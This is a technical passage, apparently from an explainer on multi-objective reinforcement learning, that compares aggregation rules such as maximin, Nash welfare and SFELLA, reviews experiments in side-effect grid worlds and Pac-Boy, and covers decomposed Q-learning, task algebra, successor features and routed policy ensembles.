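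$$U = \min(G_1, G_2, \dots, G_n)$$

The three policies score 0, 3 and 4, so the choice is (4, 4). Maximin depends only on the minimum, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of (4, 4) ends up with a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal. Maximin also needs the goals to have comparable units. If the designer multiplies the second goal's rewards by 10, the three minimums become 0, 6 and 4, and the choice changes to the policy that originally scored (6, 3).

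Multiplying the returns avoids the problem with units:

$$U = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n$$

Economists call the product of the returns Nash welfare. The three products here are 0, 18 and 16, so the agent chooses (6, 3). Moving from (4, 4) to (6, 3) raises the first return by half and lowers the second by a quarter, and the product rises because $1.5 \times 0.75$ is more than 1. Multiplying either goal's rewards by 10 doesn't change the choice, but moving the zero point can. If 10 is added to every return on the second goal, the products become 100, 78 and 56, and the agent goes back to the one-sided policy, (10, 0). The rule doesn't work with negative returns, because two of them multiply to a positive score.

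Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent could learn under any smooth rule of this kind by following the slope of the combined score. For the product of two goals, the slope is

$$\nabla(G_1 G_2) = G_2\,\nabla G_1 + G_1\,\nabla G_2$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change produced by a small adjustment of the policy. Each goal's weight is the other goal's current return. At (6, 3) the second goal has twice the weight of the first, and at (10, 0) it has all of it. Such an agent still follows a weighted sum at each moment, but the weights shift towards the goal that is doing badly. Both maximin and the product can also pick compromises that no fixed weights select, such as the household robot's divided afternoon.

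Strict maximin becomes harder to use as the number of goals grows. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that with dozens of goals, almost any action will be slightly bad for at least one of them. For example, if an action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 goals, it harms none of them only about 4% of the time. If doing nothing scores 0 on every goal, strict maximin will usually choose it.

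### Soft maximin

Soft maximin functions aim for a compromise between the minimum and the sum. The agent puts each goal's value through a curve that exaggerates losses and flattens gains, then adds the results. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, proposed several such curves. Their preferred one, the split-function exp-log loss aversion function or SFELLA, uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

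$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They also tested ELA, which uses $1 - e^{-x}$ throughout, and LELA, which adds $x$ to that. ELA leads to the same choices as Matthias Rolf's older multi-objective reward exponential (MORE), because the two differ only by a constant. A fourth function, SEBA, leaves performance rewards unchanged and squares the penalties.

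| Rule | (10, 0) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 9 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Product | 0 | 18 | 16 | (6, 3) |
| SFELLA | 2.40 | 3.33 | 3.22 | (6, 3) |
| ELA | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.96 | (4, 4) |
| LELA | 11.00 | 10.95 | 9.96 | (10, 0) |

Three functions from the same family give three different answers, so the term "soft maximin" alone doesn't specify how far an agent will go to help its worst-served goal. For positive values, SFELLA is equivalent to a product rule, since adding $\ln(G_1+1)$ and $\ln(G_2+1)$ gives the same ranking as multiplying $(G_1+1)$ by $(G_2+1)$. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when a goal gets nothing, but it also makes the ranking depend on units again. For example, if the second goal's returns are scaled down to a tenth, SFELLA chooses the one-sided policy.

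The curves differ most in how they treat losses. Under SFELLA, a gain of about 4.6 on one goal makes up for a loss of 1 on another, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. Under ELA, the score for a gain never exceeds 1, so no gain on any single other goal can make up for a loss greater than about 0.7. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for standardised values that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but the values in their test environments ranged much more widely. They suggest rescaling each goal first, but left this for future work.

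### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four small grid worlds that Peter Vamplew and co-authors published in 2021 for studying side effects. The agent receives a primary reward for finishing its task quickly and an impact reward that penalises disturbing its surroundings. The experimenters judge it by a score it never sees, the primary reward minus a large penalty for any damage left at the end.

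In BreakableBottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five cells. Each delivery earns 25 points and each step subtracts 1. The agent can carry both bottles at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one in each of the three middle cells. A dropped bottle breaks, which subtracts 50 from the hidden score but only 1 from the impact reward. UnbreakableBottles is identical except that the agent can pick up what it drops. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. In Doors, the shortest route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it.

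The main competing method was a thresholded priority rule from the same earlier work. It first brings the impact reward up to a threshold and then maximises the primary reward. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it for another 100, and repeated the process 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score.

| Environment | SFELLA, while learning | Thresholded, while learning | Plain sum, while learning | SFELLA, after training | Thresholded, after training | Plain sum, after training |
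|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

The bottle example shows how the curve changes behaviour. Carrying one bottle at a time earns a primary return of 36. Carrying both raises the expected return to about 41.6, with about a 27% chance of a breakage. Under the plain sum, the gain of 5.6 outweighs the expected loss of 0.27, so the agent carries both. Under SFELLA, the logarithm shrinks the gain to about 0.14, while the expected loss counts for about 0.31, so the agent makes two trips. Where bottles don't break, the plain sum did slightly better than both safer rules, as we should expect if the agent can repair its mistakes.

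Smith and colleagues report that SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule on three of the four tasks. However, the gains on Doors and UnbreakableBottles were small, and the 21-point deficit on Sokoban was more than three times the three gains combined. They also write in their abstract that SFELLA matched the thresholded method after learning, but their results show this only for the three tasks other than Sokoban. SFELLA's final Sokoban score is exactly what we would get if 19 of the 100 trained agents took the safe route and 81 pushed the box into the corner. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, had claimed faster learning only for BreakableBottles, and that claim is better supported.

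SFELLA's failure in Sokoban may come from how the agent learns rather than from how SFELLA ranks the routes. Applied to the returns of the two complete routes, SFELLA gives about 3.7 for the safe one and 2.1 for the corner. But the agent incurs an impact penalty as soon as it pushes the box aside, and recovers the penalty only when it puts the box back. Smith and colleagues guess more generally that securing the impact goal before pursuing the primary one may be especially important in this environment.

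In BreakableBottles, the thresholded agent sometimes picked up both bottles while exploring and then stayed where it was, because it couldn't put one down and any step towards the destination risked a breakage. Delivering the bottles was still attainable, but the agent didn't pursue it. In some runs its primary score levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, when it was exploring less and no longer got into this position. SFELLA always gives the primary reward some weight, so its agent had an incentive to keep moving.

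To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before applying SFELLA, turning its smooth curve into steps. Rounding the impact values to the nearest 0.01 left the learning score on BreakableBottles at 6.61. Steps of 1 reduced it to 4.08, and steps of 100 reduced it to 1.39, below the thresholded agent's score. On UnbreakableBottles, coarser steps in the impact values helped slightly. The comparison isn't quite fair to stepped functions in general, because the thresholded rule's step had been tuned to these tasks, while the rounding steps started at zero.

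They also multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and expected SFELLA to handle this better than the thresholded rule. When they rescaled the impact reward, SFELLA learned significantly better in 5 of the 16 cases by their count and worse in 2, and they called the support for their prediction mixed. The scores after training largely explain this. Rescaling the primary reward made almost no difference to the thresholded agent on any task, because a priority order doesn't depend on the units of the lower goal. But shrinking the impact reward to a tenth hurt that agent on three tasks, presumably because damage that used to violate the fixed threshold no longer did. With the same change, SFELLA kept its score on Doors but fell from 36 to 16 on BreakableBottles. On Sokoban, it reached the full score of 40 once the impact reward was 10 times as large. A designer who uses SFELLA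 therefore still has to choose the scale of each reward, much as they would choose weights.

### Food, drink and gold

Smith and colleagues also compared SFELLA with MORE in a foraging task that Rolf devised. The task has three cells in a row, with food at one end, drink at the other and an empty cell between them. Each step on the food cell adds 0.1 food and uses 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink cell adds 0.02 drink and uses 0.018 food. The empty cell slightly drains both. If we ignore the cost of walking, five steps of drinking for each step of eating leaves a surplus of 0.01 in both food and drink.

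An agent that added the rewards settled on one resource to avoid the walk. The agents using the two soft rules went back and forth between the resources and came close to the five-to-one ratio. MORE's agent spent 56.3% of its time drinking and 10.6% eating, and SFELLA's spent 56.9% and 10.8%. Both goals remained attainable here and these two agents pursued both, which is what the rules are supposed to achieve.

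The experimenters then added a gold cell. Standing on it drained the agent's food and drink, but its gold never ran down. When each step on the cell earned 0.1 gold, neither agent spent more than about 0.1% of its time there. At 1.6 gold per step, SFELLA's agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the cell and MORE's agent spent 40. MORE's curve is almost flat for large gains, and its agent visited the cell less often once each visit earned more than about 0.2 to 0.4 gold.

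Smith and colleagues count SFELLA's response as an advantage because it collected far more gold for a small sacrifice, an average of about −2 in food and drink over 1,000 steps. That sacrifice matters little in a simulation where nobody starves, but an animal or robot that kept making it would eventually exhaust its limited stores and could then achieve neither goal. The agent did have a memory of past rewards, but it discounted them by 1% per step. A shortage from 100 steps earlier therefore counted for only about a third of its original size, so the agent could easily miss a slow decline.

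### Averages and single episodes

As the battery robot's coin flip showed, a non-linear rule can give one score when the designer applies it to average returns and another within each episode. If $u$ is the rule and $G$ the list of returns, the two scores are

$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to the average returns or applied to each episode and then averaged. With the rules in this section, the two methods can rank options in opposite orders. Compare a guaranteed (4, 4) with a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The flip averages (5, 5), so when the rules are applied to averages, it beats (4, 4) by 5 to 4 under maximin and by 25 to 16 under the product. When they are applied to each episode, the flip scores 0 under both rules because one goal always gets nothing, so (4, 4) wins.

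Smith and colleagues' agents don't exactly follow either formula, because they apply the curve to Q-values, the expected returns from the present state onwards. SFELLA therefore treats a certain loss of 0.27 the same as a 27% chance of losing 1, whereas the gamble would score worse if the curve were applied to each episode's outcome. Q-values also leave out what the agent has already collected. Smith and colleagues gave the foraging agents this information separately, but omitted it in the four grid worlds because it hadn't improved performance.

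### Remembering past rewards

An agent that has to balance its goals within an episode needs to know which goal has received less reward so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, a research note by Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale, shows this with a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Either way, the agent arrives in the same state, where it can choose a final reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4). The score is the smaller of the two goals' totals.

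| First payment | Agent then pays goal 1 | Agent then pays goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (8, 0), score 0 | (4, 4), score 4 |
| (0, 4) | (4, 4), score 4 | (0, 8), score 0 |

An agent that remembers which goal received the first reward can earn the next reward for the other goal, and it scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only the present state cannot tell the two rows apart, so any way of choosing, even at random, is wrong half the time and averages 2.

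The same forgetful agent would do well if the designer applied maximin to average returns. If it flips a coin to decide which goal gets the final reward, its expected returns are (4, 4), so it scores 4. But in half of its episodes, one of the goals gets nothing.

The usual remedy is to add a running total of past rewards to the state:

$$s_t^{A} = \left(s_t,\ \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i r_i\right)$$

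where $r_i$ is the list of rewards at step $i$. The agent needs this total for as long as it operates, even if it has finished learning. In a video game, the rewards remain available. In a home or factory, the sensors that measured them during training may be absent or may break, and the agent can no longer follow its policy even if it still sees its surroundings perfectly.

A learned model of the rewards can sometimes replace the sensors. The designer can train it on the actual rewards from training, which is much easier than inferring rewards from human behaviour. But the model predicts averages, so in the example it would predict a first payment of (2, 2), which never occurs. The agent has never encountered that total, and no response to it can do better than 2 on average.

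In a variant of the example, the agent can choose at the outset a safe route that always pays a total of (3, 3). If it will see its rewards, it should decline, because it can get 4 by taking the random payment and then correcting the balance. If it won't, it should accept, because the random payment would get it only 2. An agent trained with visible rewards learns to decline, so it scores only 2 if the rewards are hidden after deployment. The research note therefore recommends training the agent with the reward model from the start if the real rewards won't be available later.

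In a fully predictable environment, or one that gives rewards only on the final step, the running total adds no information beyond what the agent already knows from its state. But an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values may still need the total to apply the rule, because it has to add past returns to future ones before taking the minimum.

### Why one ordinary reward can't replace these rules

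Skalse and Abate's theorem that only weighted sums reduce to an ordinary reward covers strict priorities, thresholds and maximin. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the household robot chooses between kitchen and garden twice a day, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. Its owner wants work on both each day, in either order. An ordinary reward can depend on the time of day and the job, but not on what the robot did earlier. Write $m_K$ and $m_G$ for the morning rewards for kitchen and garden, and $a_K$ and $a_G$ for the afternoon rewards. Then

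$$(m_K + a_G) + (m_G + a_K) = (m_K + a_K) + (m_G + a_G)$$

The left side adds up the rewards for the two mixed days, and the right side does the same for the two one-sided days. If each mixed day gets the highest possible daily reward, each one-sided day must get it too. The designer can make one mixed day uniquely best, for example by rewarding only kitchen work in the morning and garden work in the afternoon. But no reward makes both mixed days better than both one-sided ones unless the state includes the morning's job, which lets the designer reward whichever job is left for the afternoon. This is the same remedy as the running total.

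Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such cases exist. They used an example of the same form, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In another example, the agent must always move in the same direction on a grid. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but a reward that makes all four policies optimal also makes some policies that mix directions optimal.

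Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists in a particular case. Given a known environment and a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm compares how often each acceptable policy visits each state with how often policies that differ from it by a single action do. It then uses linear programming to find a reward that separates the two groups, or to establish that none exists. They tested it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Rules that accept several quite different ways of balancing goals are therefore likely to be hard to express as a reward.

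Soft maximin has a related limit. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no ordinary reward produces a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return in every possible history. The same holds for the exponential curve that MORE uses. Under either curve, the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent has already collected, but a reward for the present step can't depend on that total. They mention an exception for tree-like environments, where each state can have only one past. Even there, the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would stop working in a different one.

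The other rules reduce to an ordinary reward only in narrow cases. Maximin does if the same goal is worst served under every policy, because the agent can then maximise that goal alone. A single threshold followed by a second goal does if every policy reaches the threshold or if none can exceed it. An agent can still learn under non-linear rules, but the designer needs an algorithm that handles several rewards, or a state with the necessary memory.

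### When the goals exclude each other

The rules so far were applied to choices that included a compromise. Suppose instead that the goals are mutually exclusive and the agent can achieve (10, 0), (0, 4) or, by doing nothing, (0, 0). Within a single episode, maximin and the product both give all three options a score of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer complete success on one goal to doing nothing. If the agent can also choose a policy that makes token progress on both goals, worth (0.1, 0.1), both rules rank it above (10, 0).

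The other rules break the tie, but none balances the goals. Strict priority serves whichever goal is ranked first. Counting how many of the thresholds, 5 and 3, are met ranks the two successes equally and above doing nothing. SFELLA scores the two successes at 2.40 and 1.61 and chooses the first goal, as a plain sum would.

Over many episodes, the agent can alternate between the goals. If maximin is applied to average returns, the agent pursues the first goal with probability 2/7 and expects a return of about 2.9 on each goal. If the agent maximises the product of the averages instead, it chooses between the goals with an even coin flip, and the average returns are 5 on the first and 2 on the second. In any single episode, though, one goal still gets nothing.

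If neglecting a goal counts as a loss, loss-averse rules can stop the agent from acting at all. Suppose achieving either goal gives a score of −1 on the other, so that the options are (10, −1), (−1, 4) and (0, 0). Under maximin and ELA, the agent does nothing. Under SFELLA, it still pursues the first goal, because SFELLA converts these scores to a gain of 2.40 and a loss of 1.72. Smith and colleagues call this kind of standstill "decision paralysis" and suggest using it as a signal. The agent should ask a person what to do when a plain sum favours an action, the non-linear rule rejects it, and the agent has no other workable plan. The answer is useful only if the goal the person picks is still attainable when the agent receives it, and these rules give the agent no separate incentive to keep that goal attainable.

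## Learning each goal separately and combining the results

Strict priorities and soft maximin need a separate Q-value for each goal. A designer can go further and build the agent as a group of learners. Each learner receives the reward for one goal and estimates how well every action serves that goal, and the agent combines the estimates only when it chooses an action. Whether the agent can pursue all its goals depends largely on what each learner assumes about the agent's later actions.

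### Two ways to learn a goal's value

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a simple version. Each subagent has its own reward function and runs its own learning process. At every step it sends a Q-value for each available action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Having each subagent report the value of every action works better than having it recommend one. If one subagent values three actions at 10, 9 and 0 and another values them at 0, 9 and 10, they recommend different actions, but the second action has the highest total value, 18 compared with 10 for each of the others.

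The subagents can learn these values in two ways. After each move, a subagent adjusts its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } R_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } R_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)$$

Under Sarsa, $a'$ is the action that the whole agent takes next, so the subagent learns the expected return for its goal under the joint policy. Under Q-learning, the subagent assumes that the agent will act optimally for goal $i$ from the next step onwards. Its estimate approaches $Q_i^*$, and the maximum of $Q_i^*$ over the actions in a state is the goal's attainable value there.

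Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa leads to the best policy for the summed reward, while local Q-learning generally doesn't. Sarsa succeeds because the values of each goal under one shared policy add up to that policy's value for the summed reward. But the agent therefore ends up with the same policy as an ordinary agent trained on the sum, and it neglects a goal whenever doing so increases the total reward.

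The Q-learning values add up to something that the agent may be unable to get, because each one assumes a different future. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to an inequality:

$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every goal. Where the goals require different actions, the agent overestimates how good its position is.

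### An agent that never leaves the junction

Suppose three corridors of equal length meet at a junction, with a goal at the end of each. Reaching a goal earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let $V$ be the value of each goal from the junction. With local Q-learning, the learners report these values, in multiples of $V$:

| Action at the junction | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
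| Stay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Step towards goal 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |

Staying delays each goal by one step. Stepping towards goal 1 doesn't delay that goal, but it delays the other two by two steps, one out and one back. If we divide both totals by 0.9, staying is worth 3 and stepping is worth 1/0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.91. The agent therefore stays, and since its situation is the same at the next step, it stays forever.

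With $n$ corridors, staying wins if

$$n > \frac{1}{\gamma} + (n-1)\gamma, \qquad \text{that is, if } \frac{1}{n-1} < \gamma < 1$$

Two corridors never trap the agent, three trap it at any discount factor above 0.5, and ten trap it above about 0.11. A few random moves don't free it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent walks back to the junction unless it is at least four steps down a long corridor.

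Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Formally, it is a state where the best available action has a lower total than standing still would have:

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(s,a)$$

Even an agent that can't stand still can have this problem, because it can wander among several attractors without ever reaching a goal.

Mutually exclusive goals make the trap worse. Laroche and colleagues give an example in which the episode ends as soon as the agent achieves either of two goals, worth $r_1$ and $r_2$. The learners' values for waiting add up to $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, because each value is computed as if the agent will achieve that learner's goal on the next step. If both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and achieving a goal is worth 1, so the agent waits forever and achieves neither goal. With equal rewards,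 this happens at any discount factor above 0.5.

Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors in a deterministic world if the agent can undo every action with another action, no reward is negative, and

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. For an agent that moves in four directions, the limit is 1/3. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their own grid example has three fruits around the agent and a wall on the fourth side, and it traps the agent only above 0.5.

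They also rule out attractors, at any discount factor, if no action is ever worse for a goal than losing a turn. This condition holds in some scheduling problems, where working on one job only postpones the others, but not in navigation, where a step away from a goal is worse than losing a turn.

### Valuing what the group will really do

Russell and Zimdars's remedy is to have each learner evaluate the joint policy. In the corridor example, the total is then the value of an actual route that visits the three goals in some order. Waiting delays the whole route and gains nothing, so the agent sets off. Laroche and colleagues call this "empathic" rather than "egocentric" planning, and prove that it reaches the best policy for the summed reward if every learner sees the full state.

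Designers often want to give each learner only the part of the state that matters to its goal, because that makes learning much faster. A learner with a partial view can only estimate what the group will do next, and the guarantee no longer holds. A third option, "agnostic" planning, assumes that all later actions are equally likely. This also avoids attractors, but makes the agent too cautious. For example, it would not cross a bridge, because moving at random on a bridge would probably make it fall off.

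Laroche and colleagues compared the three in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 75 places where fruit can appear, and each has fruit in half of the games. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but each fruit's learner takes as input only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there.

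With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored only slightly better than a basic single learner. At 0.4, it was nearly optimal, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. The empathic agent was nearly optimal at 0.9. The agnostic agent rarely finished all the fruit because it kept too far from the ghosts.

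Lowering the discount factor makes the value of distant goals almost vanish. At a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.0001. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer detect fruit at a distance. The empathic agent, even with noise of 100 times the variance, did better than the egocentric agent.

Egocentric values are attractive partly because they are easy to learn. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples of correct values. The true value of collecting all the fruit depends on the best order of visits, while the egocentric value depends only on the distance to each fruit. The network performed better when trained on the egocentric values than on the true ones, although it would have performed much better with the true values if it had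 learned them perfectly.

Egocentric values also show when an action would make a goal unattainable, even if the agent ignores that goal, because they would fall. As with MO-MPO, the joint-policy values of an ignored goal would not show this. A designer who cares about attainability could therefore learn both, using the joint-policy values to choose actions and the egocentric values to detect when a goal would become unattainable.

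### Seeing which goals affect the agent's choices

Separate values help designers see why an agent behaves as it does. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to robot-like tasks with continuous movements. The agent learns a value for each part of the reward, all under the same policy, then optimises the weighted total. In Lunar Lander, a standard simulation, the reward has nine parts, including fuel use, speed, tilt and a bonus for landing.

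The separate values don't include the weights, so a designer can recalculate how good the current policy is under any weights without further learning. But the agent still has to train to find the best policy for the new weights.

Learning many values at once was harder than learning one. A direct version of the method did significantly worse than the standard algorithm across eight simulated tasks. Changing how the agent corrects for overestimated values allowed it to match the standard algorithm. Adding a training method that limits conflicts between the parts made it slightly better than the standard algorithm on average.

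They also measured each part's influence, roughly how far the agent's chosen action would shift if that part were removed. Influence can differ greatly from value. A part that gives the same large reward whatever the agent does has a high value and no influence. In one run of a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated except at two points. At the first, the robot risked falling into a pit, and at the second, it could no longer move forward and stood still to avoid falling.

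Low influence can mean that the agent is neglecting a goal, but it can also mean that the goal is safe whatever the agent does, or that it is already unattainable. In the last two cases, the goal's value is the same for every action. That value can help to tell them apart, since it is high for a safe goal and low for an unattainable one.

### Composing skills with "or" and "and"

Once an agent has learned several goals, a designer may want to combine the skills without more training. For "either goal will do", the agent can take the larger of the two Q-values:

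$$Q_{\text{A or B}}(s,a) = \max\left(Q_A(s,a),\, Q_B(s,a)\right)$$

The maximum of the separately learned values is exact in a deterministic world where the episode ends at the first success, because the agent loses nothing by committing to the better goal. In a random world, the maximum can be too low. Suppose the first move takes the agent to goal A or goal B with equal probability. Each goal alone has a value of 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5, but the true value is 1 because the agent is certain to reach one of them.

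To make an agent satisfy two goals at once, designers have used the average or the minimum of the goals' Q-values, but neither is reliable. For example, suppose a robot picks up one object per episode, with a discount factor of 0.9. It has learned to fetch anything blue and to fetch any cup, and its owner now wants a blue cup. There is a blue book two steps to the left, a red cup two steps to the right and a blue cup five steps ahead.

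| First move | Value for "blue" | Value for "cup" | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Left | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.815 |
| Right | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.815 |
| Ahead | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

With the minimum, the robot stays where it is. With the average, it takes one step towards the book or the red cup and then stops beside it, because picking up the wrong object would end the episode. It never heads towards the blue cup, because each skill's value refers to the nearest object that would satisfy that skill alone.

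Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman solved this problem in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by giving the agent's Q-values an extra input $g$, the state in which the episode is supposed to end. The agent gets a heavy penalty for ending anywhere else. For the task "blue", the robot therefore learns separately how good it is to head for the book, the red cup and the blue cup. When it combines tasks, it compares values for the same end state before choosing the best end state and action.

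The combined rewards for each object are as follows, with a red book added to complete the set:

| Object | Blue | Cup | Blue or cup | Blue and cup | Blue and not cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue book | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Or" takes the maximum of two tasks' values, "and" takes the minimum, and "not" subtracts a task's value from the sum of the values for the task that accepts everything and the task that accepts nothing. After learning "blue" and "cup", the robot can carry out all 16 tasks defined by which of these four objects they accept.

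The algebra is exact under strict assumptions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, with no discounting. They may differ only in the rewards for ending an episode, which can take two values, one for success and one for failure. A goal such as "use little energy" doesn't meet these assumptions because its reward accumulates over the whole episode.

"And" also means only that a single final state satisfies both tasks. It doesn't cover fetching a blue book and then a red cup unless the designer includes a state in which the robot has fetched both among the possible final states.

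If the goals can't both be met, for example because there is no blue cup in the room, the minimum gives every object the failure reward. The robot then has no reason to prefer one object to another, so if each step reduces the reward, it picks up the nearest one. But it can detect the problem before it moves, because no possible ending has a success value. The ordinary minimum doesn't reveal this kind of problem. For the battery robot with 10 steps left, the ordinary minimum is 1, even though the robot can't finish both goals.

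### Agents that can be redirected

Another approach is to train one agent whose policy takes the goal as an input alongside the state. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey such policies in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They define a goal as both a compact description that the network takes as input and a function that measures progress. The description can be a position, an image or a sentence, and a user changes the agent's behaviour by changing the description.

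When goals trade off against each other, the policy can take a list of weights as input. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, study such policies in simulated robots. With weights (0.5, 0.5), a running robot treats speed and energy saving as equally important, while (0.75, 0.25) shifts the balance towards speed. To explain what a policy has learned, the researchers group short stretches of its behaviour, retrain a copy of the policy with a different group left out each time, and record how the return on each goal changes. The changes might show, for example, that long leaps increase speed but use more energy.

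Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, separate what a policy does from how much each result is worth. Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of the same features, such as loaves baked, cakes baked and flour left. For each stored policy $\pi$, the agent learns its feature expectations $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted totals of each feature that it expects after taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. Any new weights $w$ then give a Q-value by multiplication:

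$$Q_w^\pi(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose one stored policy is expected to produce 4 loaves and no cakes, and another is expected to produce no loaves and 3 cakes. With new weights of 1 for a loaf and 2 for a cake, the policies score 4 and 6, and the agent can switch to cakes immediately. In each state, it takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy. If its estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for the new weights as every stored policy.

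The guarantee depends on which policies are stored. If every stored policy uses up the flour, the expected amount left over is 0 whatever the agent does first. The agent then sees no benefit in saving flour, even if the new weights reward only leftover flour. Attainable value is the maximum over all policies, and the store may contain only a few of them.

### Routing experience to different policies

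A single network that takes the goals' weights as input has to learn very different behaviours if the goals conflict. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) trains a small set of policies and divides the experience among them. In each round, the algorithm draws a set of weights and runs some episodes. It estimates how well every policy would score on each episode under those weights, gives the episode to the policy with the highest estimate, and updates each policy only on the episodes it received.

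They measure conflict by how much the policies' behaviour overlaps. Let $d_h^k(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $k$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\bar d_h$ be the average of these probabilities over all $K$ policies. The conflict coefficient is

$$\Gamma = \max_{h,k} \left( \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_h^k(s,a)^2}{\bar d_h(s,a)} - 1 \right)$$

$\Gamma$ is 0 if all policies behave identically and $K-1$ if they never choose the same action in the same state at the same step. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total shortfall of an algorithm of this kind over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors for the difficulty of exploring. The bound is therefore twice as large for four policies with no overlap as for four identical ones.

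To test the connection, they kept a simulated world fixed and moved two goals further apart:

| Separation of goals | Conflict coefficient | Reduction in shortfall from routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 5.77 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 36.03 |

Routing made no difference when the goals coincided and helped most when they were far apart. But the coefficient doesn't measure whether goals exclude each other. One robot might clean the kitchen in the morning and weed the garden in the afternoon, while another does the same jobs in the reverse order. The two never overlap, so the coefficient is at its maximum, yet both robots finish both jobs.

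On MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the routed policies succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues also assigned episodes at random to the same number of policies, which shows how much of the gain comes from having more policies. This version succeeded 81.3% of the time. On three simulated robots with two goals each, routing gave the largest hypervolume, between 7% and 14% above the strongest of the three published methods in the main comparison, but the reported ranges of variation overlap on two of the robots.

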